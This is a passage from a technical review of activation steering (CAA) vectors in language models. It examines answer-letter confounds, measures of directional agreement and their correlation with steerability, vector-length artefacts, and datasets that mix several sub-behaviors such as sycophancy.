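A letter bias that remains after balancing could come from the vector or from the layers after the steered one. To work on every question, the same vector has to raise the logit of A when (A) is the myopic answer and the logit of B when (B) is. Later layers therefore have to combine "more myopic" with the information about which letter belongs to which option. If they do this better when the myopic option comes last, for instance, even a pure myopia vector would show a letter bias.

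The simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues has only one matrix between the steered activation and the logits, so swapping the letters reverses the sign of the slope. Under this model, every balanced dataset would have an average steerability of zero. Any dataset that steers in the right direction under both letters must therefore rely on computation in later layers that the simplified model leaves out.

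*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence from another task that a vector's effect can depend more on the setting where it is applied than on the one it came from. The vectors were meant to make Google's Gemma 3 12B acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue in the prompt. Vectors from every dataset worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, even when they had no effect on the dataset that produced them. A vector from a dataset that seems unsteerable may therefore contain something useful that can't be detected by testing it on that dataset.

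In other cases, the vector itself is the problem. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) describe a vector that seemed to repair a model's logic but mostly changed its output label. Llama 3.2 1B had to decide whether a statement followed from a premise or contradicted it. It answered "entailment" every time, so it missed all 4,957 contradictions. Yuan and Vlachos computed a vector from the average difference between the model's successes and failures. But all the successes were entailments and all the failures were contradictions, so the vector also represented the difference between the two labels.

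Applying the vector only to the kinds of question that the model got wrong raised accuracy to 100%. On questions that the model already answered correctly 99.6% of the time, the vector lowered accuracy to 40.4%, because the model now called many valid inferences contradictions. On three other reasoning tests, skipping the vector and adding a constant to the label's logit gave exactly the same accuracy as steering. The vector produced the full improvement when added only at the final label, and none when added only during the reasoning before it.

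Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength restores the contradictions without damaging the entailments. But their strength sweep lists 100% accuracy on the source data at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Accuracy collapses only at 1.5, the strength they used. The case is also extreme, because their pairs were completely unbalanced and they steered at layer 13 of 16, close to the output. Tan and colleagues balanced their pairs and steered Llama 2 at layer 13 of 32. Yuan and Vlachos's result shows that a steering vector can act as a switch between labels, but not that CAA vectors usually do.

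### From multiple choice to free text

A vector that encodes only "answer B rather than A" should have no useful effect on free text, which has no answer letters. By this test, at least some CAA vectors encode more than the answer letter. Braun notes that Panickssery and colleagues found meaningful effects for their seven behaviors both on multiple-choice questions and in free text scored by GPT-4.

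Later results are more mixed. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) removes the answer letters. In each of its pairs, the same question is followed directly by the full text of either the matching or the non-matching answer, and GPT-4 rates the steered responses from 1 to 10. The difference-of-means vector did best on most of the datasets, as it had on multiple choice. This comparison doesn't test whether a vector from one format works in the other, because the free-text vectors came from free-text pairs.

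Luo, Liang and Xuan studied vectors meant to reduce sycophancy in *SteerCheck* (2026). On independent forced-choice data, the gain in logit margin carried over only in Qwen, and no gain in accuracy carried over in any of the selected cases. Three raters' judgments of open-ended answers supported an improvement in correcting factual errors in DeepSeek's model but not in Qwen, so forced-choice results were a poor guide to free text in both models. The automatic judge agreed too poorly with the raters to settle the matter.

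Format can also affect vectors extracted from free text. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) extracted vectors from positive and negative examples of writing styles and used them to steer summaries and emails. Steering sometimes weakened when the task changed, and its success varied substantially between traits. If a vector fails on emails, it may have captured something in the examples other than the style, or the style may take a different form in emails.

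Using free text removes the letters but introduces other surface features. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) generates its pairs by giving the model two system prompts, one asking for the behavior and the other for its opposite. The resulting examples are natural for the model, but the two answers can differ in length and tone. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) instead uses 200 sentence pairs for each of five personality traits, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. Matching gives better protection against surface features, but the sentences may be less like what the model would write by itself.

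### Running the checks

The easiest check is to ask every test question twice with the options in opposite order, so that the positive answer is once (A) and once (B). The average of the two slopes estimates the effect on the behavior, and half their difference estimates the effect of the letter and its position. This works better than comparing different questions sorted by letter, because the content stays the same. Replacing A and B with other labels then shows whether the letters matter or only the order. For Yes/No questions, two useful checks are replacing the words with "Agree" and "Disagree" and rewriting each statement to say the opposite. If the bias switches to the other answer word when the statement is reversed, it concerns content.

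Steering with the surface feature alone shows how much of the effect it can produce. For the letter, the vector is

$$t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, \mathrm{B}) - a(x_i, \mathrm{A})\big]$$

In the example with two numbers, this gives (0, 3), which has no behavior component. The same recipe works for length, using long and short answers that show the behavior equally, and for tone, using polite and curt ones. The surface vector should have the same norm as the original for the comparison. At late layers, a simpler comparison is to add a constant to the logit of the favored label.

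The next step is to remove the surface direction from the steering vector and steer again:

$$s' = s - \frac{s \cdot t}{t \cdot t}\, t$$

If the behavior's true direction overlaps with $t$, this also removes some of the behavior, so a weaker effect alone proves little. The gap between the two letter orders is more informative.

A scrambled vector can serve as a further control, but it is hard to interpret without its similarity to both $s$ and $t$. It is made by swapping the positive and negative examples in randomly chosen pairs and averaging again, which keeps the questions and the format but does not always remove the behavior. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of such vectors in Qwen3 14B still had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original. Four of the 320 had a larger average effect than the original, and all four had a similarity above 0.8. This happens because when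 the pair differences share a strong direction, adding them with random signs often gives that direction or its opposite. In the example with two numbers, where the letter dominates, scrambling would tend to produce a letter vector.

To test whether a vector has picked up the answer format, one can build one vector from multiple-choice pairs and another from full answers of matched length, then try both on multiple-choice questions and open-ended prompts. Comparisons should use the same kind of test for both vectors, because the test format alone can make steering look strong or weak. A separate coherence score also matters, since *Sweep Less, Steer More* notes that a judge can mistake an over-steered model's nonsense for hallucination and count it as success.

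| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Slopes change sign when the options swap places, and the letter vector has the same effect | The vector mostly contains the letter |
| The letter gap shrinks once the letter direction is gone, and the average effect remains | The vector contains the behavior and some of the letter |
| The letter gap stays the same after the removal | Later layers handle the two orders differently, or $t$ missed part of the letter's representation |
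| Only the vector from full answers works on open-ended prompts | The multiple-choice vector depends on its format |
| Slopes are small in both orders and both vectors fail in both formats | Surface features are unlikely to be the main problem |

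## Checking whether the training examples agree on a direction

A difference-of-means vector averages over contrastive pairs, so it describes all of them if they shift the activation in much the same direction. If their directions vary widely, the vector may describe none of them, and adding it to a new input may have little effect or do harm. Pairs can disagree in direction even when no surface feature is the cause, for instance because the dataset mixes several behaviors or because the model represents the behavior along a curve. Researchers can measure this disagreement from the training activations before steering, and several studies have tested whether it predicts which behaviors steer badly.

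### Three measures

Let $\delta_i = a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)$ be the activation difference for pair $i$, so that the steering vector $s$ is the average of the $\delta_i$. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between these differences and the vector:

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i \cdot s}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|s\|}$$

The value of $c$ is 1 if all the differences point the same way and falls towards 0 as they scatter. Braun points out that $c$ depends on how the examples are paired. Matching each positive example with a different negative one leaves $s$ unchanged but changes every $\delta_i$, and therefore $c$.

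The discriminability index, $d'$, ignores the pairing. It projects all the activations onto the line through the positive and negative averages, and compares the gap between the two groups with their spread along that line:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average projections of the two groups, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. If both groups are bell-shaped and equally wide, a cutoff halfway between them misclassifies 16% of the examples at $d' = 2$ and 2% at $d' = 4$.

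Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, use a signal-to-noise ratio, which counts the spread in every direction rather than only along the vector:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|s\|^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^-)}$$

$\Sigma^+$ and $\Sigma^-$ are the covariance matrices of the positive and negative activations, and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ adds up the variances of all the dimensions.

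All three measures compare the length of the steering vector with something else:

| Measure | What it divides the vector's length by |
|---|---|
| Directional agreement | The typical length of a pair's difference |
| $d'$ | The spread of each group along the vector |
| Square root of the signal-to-noise ratio | The spread of both groups in all directions |

These measures can disagree. In the earlier example of four pairs, the balanced vector (1, 0) captured the behavior exactly, yet directional agreement was only 0.32. The signal-to-noise ratio was also low, at 0.22, because the letter added a lot of variance. But $d'$ was infinite, since every positive example lay at 1 along the vector and every negative one at 0. Differences in topic between questions cancel within each pair, so they don't affect directional agreement, but they lower the signal-to-noise ratio.

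### Why disagreement makes the vector short

If all the differences have the same length $L$, directional agreement has a simple form:

$$c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\delta_i \cdot s}{L\,\|s\|} = \frac{s \cdot s}{L\,\|s\|} = \frac{\|s\|}{L}$$

The second step holds because the $\delta_i$ average to $s$. Directional agreement is therefore the length of $s$ divided by the length of a typical difference. For example, two equally long differences that point in opposite directions average to a vector of length zero. When the lengths vary, $\|s\|/L$, with $L$ now the average length, is exactly the average cosine weighted by length. This is close to the unweighted average if the lengths vary little or are unrelated to the cosines.

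Braun measured the inverse ratio, the length of each difference divided by the length of the steering vector, on 500 pairs per dataset. The ratio centered near 2 (a cosine of about 0.5) for the most steerable datasets and above 4 (a cosine below 0.25) for the least steerable. If the 500 differences had pointed in unrelated directions, the ratio would have been about 22 and the cosine about 0.04, so a dataset with a ratio somewhat above 4 still has a weak common direction.

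The difference vectors of individual pairs align much less with each other than with their mean. If $c$ is the average cosine between these vectors and their mean, the average cosine between two different vectors is roughly $c^2$, assuming there are many vectors of equal length. That is about 0.25 for the most steerable datasets, an angle of 75 degrees, and below 0.06 for the least steerable. Even in a dataset that steers well, most of the difference between the two halves of a pair is specific to that pair.

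The same arithmetic determines how many pairs a stable vector needs. The cosine between a vector from $n$ pairs and the vector one would get from unlimited pairs is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1 - c^2}{n\,c^2}}}$$

With an agreement of 0.25, this gives a cosine of 0.63 for 10 pairs, 0.93 for 100 and 0.95 for 150. With an agreement of 0.5, 10 pairs already give 0.88. These numbers fit Braun's experiment well. He compared vectors from subsets of the data with a vector from all 500 pairs, and most datasets passed 0.9 by 100 pairs and 0.95 by 150. Vectors for the more steerable datasets settled faster, but this is not independent evidence of a link between agreement and steerability, because agreement largely determines how fast a vector settles. Low agreement is a different problem from a poorly estimated vector. At an agreement of 0.25, the 250 pairs that Braun normally used give a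 cosine of 0.97, so more data would hardly change the direction.

### Agreement and steerability in Llama 2

For each of 36 multiple-choice datasets, Braun and colleagues computed a vector from 250 pairs, added it at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 other questions. About a third of the questions across all the datasets were anti-steerable, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3% to 50%.

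Datasets with higher directional agreement had larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions. In the six most steerable datasets, most of the cosines were high, while in the six least steerable ones, the differences were dispersed and some were perpendicular to the vector. The positive and negative activations also formed two distinct groups along the vector in the steerable datasets but overlapped heavily in the others. Braun's thesis reports that directional agreement and separation both have statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect, the anti-steerable share and the steerability ranking. It also finds that $d'$ correlates significantly with three other measures of overlap, so the separation result does not depend on the choice of index.

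Braun tests a rival explanation, that a single steering strength might fail because some inputs need a much larger push than others. If the length of a pair's difference indicates how large a push that input needs, the lengths should vary unusually widely in unsteerable datasets. However, the distribution of lengths has a single peak in every dataset, and after the lengths are divided by the dataset's average, the distributions look about the same for steerable and unsteerable datasets. Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from inconsistent direction rather than inconsistent magnitude.

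This argument is reasonable but indirect, because the length of a difference includes everything that changes between the two answers. In the example with four pairs, most of the length came from the letter, and the behavior needed a push of only 1. A direct test would find the best strength for each question separately.

Some disagreement among training examples is harmless. For instance, balancing the answer letters across examples lowers agreement without making the steering vector worse. Explaining the correlation across datasets therefore requires explaining why the disagreement in unsteerable datasets is harmful.

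### Six more models

Bhattarai and Alhanai tested whether these results hold for models other than Llama 2. They used six chat models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 38 multiple-choice datasets covering personality and opinions (26), truthfulness (5) and safety (7). They used half of each dataset to compute the vector and the separation measures, and the other half to measure steerability as the slope of the logit difference. They repeated this at each layer and treated every combination of dataset and layer as one observation.

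Besides directional agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio, they tried two more elaborate measures. Manifold capacity reflects the smallest number of random dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate the positive activations from the negative ones. Intrinsic dimension uses the distances between neighboring points to estimate how many dimensions the pair differences occupy. Each range in the table covers the six models. Each cell in the last two columns gives the linear (Pearson) correlation followed by the rank (Spearman) correlation.

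| Measure | Linear correlation with steerability | Rank correlation | Controlling for layer | Controlling for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.62 to 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.72 | 0.74 / 0.56 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.56 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.67 | 0.47 / 0.40 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | −0.08 to 0.29 | 0.07 / −0.05 | 0.33 / 0.20 |

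To control for layer, Bhattarai and Alhanai subtracted each layer's average from both steerability and the separation measure, then correlated what remained. This compares datasets at the same depth, so it is relevant to why some behaviors steer worse than others. Controlling for dataset compares layers within one dataset, which is relevant to choosing where to steer. Agreement and the signal-to-noise ratio predict steerability in both comparisons, although the rank correlations are weaker across layers.

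Bhattarai and Alhanai call the signal-to-noise ratio the best predictor. It has the highest linear correlation in five of the six models, but directional agreement has a slightly higher rank correlation in all six. The difference is too small to favor one measure over the other. The results are also less precise than they may appear, because neighboring layers of a model have similar activations. Measuring 38 datasets at about 30 layers therefore provides much less information than measuring a thousand independent datasets would.

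Overall, intrinsic dimension correlates only weakly with steerability. If unsteerable behaviors simply occupied more dimensions, the correlation would be strongly negative. It is mostly negative for the personality and opinion datasets, but positive for the truthfulness and safety datasets, and it almost disappears when datasets are compared at the same layer. Bhattarai and Alhanai suspect that intrinsic dimension mostly reflects how representations change with depth.

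### A test with a known direction

Nobody knows the true direction of a behavior in a real model, so Bhattarai and Alhanai also generated artificial activations using a direction they had chosen. Each activation was the sum of one target feature, $v_0$, and 20 to 120 background features drawn from a larger set whose directions overlapped. The target feature was somewhat stronger on average in the positive examples than in the negative ones, while the background features followed the same distribution in both. They computed a difference-of-means vector from 400 pairs and measured its cosine with $v_0$. They ran 6,000 such simulations, varying the number of dimensions, the overlap, the number of active features and the strength of the target.

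The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with recovery of the true direction, and directional agreement had one of 0.90. Both measures correlated only modestly with the number of active background features (−0.33) and essentially not at all with how much the features' directions overlapped (−0.01). Bhattarai and Alhanai infer that these measures predict steerability because they indicate whether the vector points in the behavior's true direction.

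The synthetic result is less informative than 0.91 suggests, because it follows almost directly from the way they built the data. Let $R$ be the signal-to-noise ratio computed with the true difference between the groups. If the background varies independently from example to example, the cosine between the vector from $n$ pairs and the true direction is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + 1/(nR)}}$$

With $n$ fixed at 400, the cosine has to rise with $R$, from about 0.53 at $R = 0.001$ to 0.89 at $R = 0.01$. In this simulation, the vector differs from the true direction only because of random noise that averaging has not removed.

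This kind of noise is probably not the main problem in the real datasets, where a few hundred pairs give a stable vector. A stable vector can still be wrong if some other feature consistently accompanies the behavior, and the simulation contains no such feature. If the positive answer in the four-pair example were always (B), directional agreement would be 1, but the vector would mostly represent the letter. High agreement means that the pairs share something, which may or may not be the behavior.

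### Results that do not fit

Bas and Novak found no relationship. Across their 50 behaviors, the separation between the positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with the average trait score of the steered answers, and a rank correlation of −0.122. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes anything near the correlations that Bhattarai and Alhanai report.

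However, Bas and Novak describe their separation measure in two ways. They first define it as the average activation difference between positive and negative examples. In their list of statistical tests, they describe it as the difference in trait expression between the examples, which would be a judge's score for the texts rather than a property of the activations. Their regression fits the second description better. A slope of −0.055 and a correlation of −0.045 imply that separation varies across behaviors about 0.8 times as much as the trait scores do. Such similar variation would be expected if separation were another score on the same 0–100 scale, but it would be a coincidence if separation were a distance in activation space.

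Even under the first description, the result wouldn't contradict Braun's. The length of a vector is a different measure from directional agreement, which divides by the length of the differences, and from $d'$, which divides by the spread of the groups. The outcome also differs, because an average trait score includes whatever the model would have shown without steering. If the average covers both weak and strong settings, a long vector may score higher than a shorter one at low strengths and lower at high strengths, where its text breaks down first. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector's direction matters far more than its length, which is close to Braun's view.

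They also noticed that the activation difference shrank as they added examples, while steering improved. Averaging explains this too, because a vector from few pairs still contains noise in random directions, which makes it longer. At an agreement of 0.25, a vector from 10 pairs is about 60% longer than one from unlimited pairs.

Braun's comparison of seven kinds of training prompt raises a more serious difficulty. Adding an instruction to show or avoid the behavior made the differences agree much more. When the prompt had an instruction but no answer token, vectors computed from only 10 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector in most datasets. By the convergence formula above, this requires a directional agreement of about 0.7 or more, well above the 0.5 of the best datasets with standard prompts. If disagreement among the training pairs caused steering to fail, these vectors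 should have worked better, but no prompt type clearly outperformed the others.

Adding instructions may raise agreement because every positive example then contains a request for the behavior and every negative example a request to avoid it, so the contrast between the two requests appears in each pair's difference. This raises agreement whether or not the contrast affects answers to new questions. Agreement is therefore a poor way to choose between methods for making a vector, even if it can rank datasets that all use the same method.

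The seven kinds of vectors steered about equally well, although the cosine similarity between some of them was as low as 0.07. Vectors from prompts with similar components were the most alike. Braun suggests that choosing an answer letter and continuing the text after one require different representations, which would explain why vectors made with and without the answer token differ so much.

Two almost perpendicular vectors can have the same effect if each has a small component along the direction that most changes the answer. If each has a cosine of 0.26 with that direction and they share nothing else, their cosine with each other would be 0.26 × 0.26, or about 0.07. Most of each vector would then be irrelevant to steering, and directional agreement would mainly measure whether the training pairs share the irrelevant part. Braun instead concludes that the vectors are alternative linear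 approximations of one nonlinear behavior, which is also compatible with the cosines.

### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Neither Braun nor Bhattarai and Alhanai rescaled their vectors to a common length. Braun added the raw average difference at a strength of 1, and Bhattarai and Alhanai multiplied the raw average by a range of strengths and measured the slope. Tan and colleagues rescaled only the vectors from altered prompts and assumed that each dataset's original vector already had a suitable length. Disagreement among the training examples shortens the vector, so it will lower the measured steerability even if the direction is good.

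To see this, let $g_j$ be the gradient of the logit difference on question $j$, which describes how fast the logit difference changes as the activation moves in each direction. For small pushes, the effect of steering is

$$\Delta m_j \approx \lambda\, g_j \cdot s = \lambda\,\|s\|\,\|g_j\| \cos(g_j, s) = \lambda\, c\, L\,\|g_j\| \cos(g_j, s)$$

The last step replaces $\|s\|$ with $cL$. Suppose two datasets have differences of length 10, and moving one unit along either steering vector raises the logit difference by 0.5. If the first dataset has an agreement of 0.5, its vector has length 5 and its slope is 2.5. If the second has an agreement of 0.25, its vector has length 2.5 and its slope is 1.25. The two directions are equally effective per unit length, and doubling the strength for the second dataset would make its effect match the first. But a plot of agreement against steerability would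 show a clear relationship. Measuring the slope over a different range of strengths doesn't remove this relationship, because a short vector has a small slope over any range.

The other two measures have the same problem, since both have the vector's length in the numerator. Bhattarai and Alhanai provide some evidence on how much length alone can predict. For the 26 personality and opinion datasets, they correlated steerability with the squared length of the vector, without dividing by the variance:

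| Model | Squared length | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.64 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.67 / 0.62 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.72 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.60 / 0.54 | 0.76 / 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.03 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.63 |

In the Qwen and Gemma models, length alone does nearly as well as the full ratio, and for Qwen 3 4B length has the higher linear correlation. In the Llama models, length has almost no linear correlation, although the rank correlations are still moderate. Bhattarai and Alhanai take this comparison as support for using the full ratio, but the ratio could predict better only because it better measures how hard the vector pushes. The comparison pools all the layers, and the scale of the residual stream changes with depth, so a vector of a given length is a large push at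 one layer and a small one at another. Dividing by the variance partly corrects for this.

Length can't explain everything, because in the formula $\Delta m_j$ is negative whenever $\cos(g_j, s)$ is negative, however long the vector is. The share of anti-steerable questions therefore shouldn't depend on length, at least while the effects remain roughly linear. This makes Braun's finding that datasets with low agreement have more anti-steerable questions better evidence about direction than any correlation with the slope. The dataset averages are also evidence about direction. Those for the six most steerable datasets ranged from 2.12 to 3.15 across prompt types, while those for the six least steerable were negative for some prompt types, and shortening a vector would shrink its effect but not reverse it.

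Another way around the problem is to choose a separate strength for each concept. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* for 20 concepts, such as humor, hedging and an obsession with the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. For each concept, they searched over all the layers and nine strengths from 0.5 to 4.5, and kept the setting with the best average of concept score and coherence in free text. Such a search would largely compensate for a vector that is too short by a factor of two or three.

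Robertson and colleagues made each vector from five pairs of system prompts applied to the same 100 questions, so they could separate disagreement between prompts from disagreement between questions. Their measure, granularity, divides the average cosine between differences that share a question by the average cosine between all differences. A high value means the prompts agree on a direction for any one question, but this direction changes from question to question. Concepts with higher granularity tended to reach lower scores even after the search, with a correlation of −0.46. The authors call this a Pearson correlation in the abstract and a Spearman correlation in the text. They describe the plot as covering 20 concepts in one model, but the p-value they report fits a sample of all 60 combinations of concept and model much better.

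This is moderate evidence that some disagreement limits steering for reasons other than length. The relationship is weaker than the correlations of about 0.7 on multiple-choice questions, which is expected if part of those correlations comes from arithmetic, though the tasks and measures also differ. Robertson and colleagues also found that concepts with similarly strong overall agreement could differ widely in how well they steered. Some concepts, such as hallucination, had a granularity well below 1, which means that differences sharing a question agreed less than differences in general. The wording of the prompts must then have caused much of the disagreement. Averaging over prompts removes this kind of disagreement, much as balancing removes the answer letter, but if the direction really changes between questions, any single vector will be a compromise.

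The researchers also used agreement to narrow down where to steer. They ranked the layers by agreement at the end of the prompt and searched only the top 15. This cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2, with almost no change in the final score, though it noticeably hurt the results in 8 of the 60 combinations of concept and model.

### Why the studies claim only a correlation

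Bhattarai and Alhanai write that a third factor could cause both separation and steerability, and that separation might be a geometric property that the model doesn't use to compute its answer. For Braun, the third factor is a coherent linear representation of the behavior. If a model had one, its training pairs would agree on a direction, and it would respond well to a steering vector along that direction. Proving this, he argues, would require shaping a model's representations during training and observing the effect on steering, which isn't feasible while nobody can identify the true representation of a behavior.

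Training pairs are much easier to change than the model, and Braun changed them in the experiment with prompt types. Instructions made the pairs agree more but did not improve steering. This is evidence against the idea that disagreement among the pairs causes unreliable steering, though something in the model could still cause both. Braun also concludes that better training data can't fix unreliable steering, but all seven prompt types used the same questions, so ambiguous or badly written questions would have harmed all of them.

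### Separating direction from length

The most useful control is to give all the vectors the same length before comparing datasets. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) noticed that the raw lengths of CAA vectors vary between behaviors and layers, and rescaled the vectors for seven behaviors to their average length at each layer. Because the scale of the residual stream differs between layers and models, Raj also reports the size of each steering intervention as a fraction of the stream's typical length. Raj studied how far a model can be steered before it loses other capabilities, and did not test whether agreement still predicts steerability after rescaling. Repeating Bhattarai and Alhanai's analysis with rescaled vectors would settle much of the question.

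Rescaling changes what the slope measures. In the four-pair example, the short vector (1, 0) is exactly the shift that turns a non-matching answer into a matching one, and stretching it to the length of a typical difference would make it more than three times as long. The raw slope measures the effect of the average shift, while the rescaled slope measures how much effect its direction has for a given length. If a dataset looks unsteerable by the raw slope but normal by the rescaled slope, a larger steering strength should fix it.

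It also helps to measure agreement on pairs that were not used to compute the vector, because with few pairs, each difference makes up a noticeable part of the average it is compared with. Ten unrelated directions would have an average cosine of about 0.32 with their own mean, which could be mistaken for a weak common direction. On held-out pairs, the expected cosine would be zero. When the answer letter is known to cause variation, removing its direction from every difference before measuring agreement gives a fairer figure. In the four-pair example, this raises agreement from 0.32 to 1.

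If agreement is still low after these corrections, one can test whether that matters by discarding the pairs whose directions differ most from the vector, recomputing the vector from the rest, and rescaling it to its original length. The new vector should be tested on the same questions as the old one. If it steers no better, the discarded pairs probably did little harm. If it steers better on some questions and worse on others, the dataset may contain more than one behavior.

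## Testing for several behaviors mixed in one dataset

One label can cover several behaviors that a model represents separately. For example, three of Tan and colleagues' datasets concern corrigibility, the willingness to have one's goals changed. The new goal is more helpful and harmless in one dataset, neutral in another and more dangerous in the third. Pooling all three would mean looking for one direction that makes a model accept good and bad goals alike. But if the model's answer depends mostly on how good the new goal is, the pairs about better goals and those about dangerous ones may point in nearly opposite directions.

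A single dataset can also mix several behaviors. Tan and colleagues' system prompt for encouraging myopic reward described the model as short-sighted "particularly with respect to planning", but the typical question in the dataset is about money. A model may represent short-sightedness about planning separately from short-sightedness about money.

### What averaging does to a mixture

Suppose a dataset contains $K$ equally common sub-behaviors. Each pair that shows sub-behavior $k$ has the activation difference $L u_k$, where the $u_k$ are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The steering vector and its cosine with each direction are then

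$$s = \frac{L}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k, \qquad \|s\| = \frac{L}{\sqrt{K}}, \qquad \cos(u_k, s) = \frac{L/K}{L/\sqrt{K}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{K}}$$

Directional agreement is therefore 0.71 for two sub-behaviors, 0.5 for four and 0.25 for sixteen. In Braun's least steerable datasets it was below 0.25, so mixing alone could explain the result only if each dataset contained more than sixteen unrelated sub-behaviors. Even the most steerable datasets, at about 0.5, would have to contain four. Such numbers are implausible when all the questions in a dataset are supposed to test one trait.

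Relaxing two of the assumptions makes low agreement even harder to produce. If the sub-behaviors' directions overlap, with a cosine of $\rho$ between any two of them, agreement becomes $\sqrt{(1 + (K-1)\rho)/K}$. This never falls below $\sqrt{\rho}$, so with a cosine of just 0.1, agreement stays above 0.31 however many sub-behaviors there are. Agreement also rises if some sub-behaviors are more common than others, because the vector moves towards the common ones.

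But mixing may not be the only cause of low agreement, because even in a dataset with a single behavior, most of each difference is specific to the pair. If pairs have an agreement of $c_0$ with their own sub-behavior's direction, the agreement for a whole dataset with $K$ sub-behaviors is $c_0/\sqrt{K}$. With $c_0 = 0.5$, as in the best datasets, four sub-behaviors would lower it to 0.25. Mixing could plausibly explain the gap between the best and worst datasets, but not the low agreement found in all of them.

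Low agreement also doesn't determine the vector's effect on the model. The table compares a pooled vector with one made only from the sub-behavior in question, at the same steering strength. It leaves out pair-specific variation and any effect that one sub-behavior's direction has on another sub-behavior.

| Mixture | Agreement | Effect relative to the sub-behavior's own vector |
|---|---|---|
| Two at right angles, 50/50 | 0.71 | 0.5 on both |
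| Four at right angles, equal shares | 0.50 | 0.25 on all |
| Two at right angles, 80/20 | 0.82 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Two opposed, 80/20 | 0.60 | 0.6 and −0.6 |
| Two opposed, 60/40 | 0.20 | 0.2 and −0.2 |

Sub-behaviors whose directions are at right angles dilute one another, but the vector still pushes every input the right way. Anti-steerable inputs appear when the directions oppose each other, because the vector points in the majority's direction and pushes the minority backwards. Two opposed sub-behaviors can produce an agreement of 0.2, while it would take twenty-five sub-behaviors at right angles to do the same. If the two opposed sub-behaviors are equally common, they cancel out, and no steering strength will help.

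### Two peaks in the slopes

Tan and colleagues found two clusters of slopes for myopic reward and several other datasets, and mixing is one possible cause. By the arithmetic above, unequal shares of unrelated sub-behaviors would produce two clusters, both above zero. Some of these datasets have a cluster below zero, which requires directions that at least partly oppose each other.

The answer letter can also produce two clusters in a dataset with only one behavior, as in the earlier example with slopes of 3 and −1. The options for myopic reward are written out in full instead of as Yes or No, but the letter can still affect the slopes. If two clusters remain after averaging each question's slopes over both option orders, the next step is to read the questions in each cluster and see whether, for example, one is mostly about money and the other about planning.

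Two opposed sub-behaviors should also show up in the training pairs, as a distinct group of differences with clearly negative cosines to the vector. Braun describes the differences in the least steerable datasets as dispersed or even orthogonal to the vector, which sounds more like many scattered directions than two opposed ones. The single peak he found in the lengths of the differences doesn't rule out mixing, because two groups of differences that point in opposite directions can have the same lengths.

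### Splitting sycophancy by hand

The most direct evidence that one label can cover several representations comes from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which defined three behaviors in advance and compared them: sycophantic agreement (repeating a user's false claim), genuine agreement (repeating a true one) and sycophantic praise (such as "You are fantastic"). The researchers used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple facts, and varied independently whether the user was right and whether the response contained praise. They kept only questions the model answered correctly when asked neutrally, so that ignorance would not count as sycophancy.

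In Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30 onward. The praise direction stayed nearly perpendicular to both, with cosines below 0.2 at every layer. Whether a dataset counts as mixed can therefore depend on the layer.

Steering gave better evidence that praise is separate from agreement than that the two kinds of agreement are separate from each other. Averaged over layers, the vectors changed their target behaviors by 16.6, 8.7 and 9.3 percentage points, while the largest change in either of the other behaviors averaged about 1 point or less. But the test could hardly have failed for the two kinds of agreement, because the unsteered model already agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. A vector that increased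 all agreement would have raised sycophantic agreement and left genuine agreement at 100%. Likewise, a vector that reduced all agreement would have lowered genuine agreement and barely changed sycophantic agreement, which was already near zero. The praise results don't have this flaw, since an agreement vector could have raised praise and a praise vector could have raised sycophantic agreement.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also tested questions about common misconceptions, where the unsteered model agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its answers. The sycophantic-agreement vector changed its target behavior 4.5 times as much as it changed any other behavior, and the genuine-agreement vector 2.9 times as much. This is better evidence of separation, though the separation is weaker. In longer conversations where the user kept pushing a false belief, the model reversed its position an average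 of 0.14 more times with the sycophantic-agreement vector and 0.10 more times with the genuine-agreement vector.

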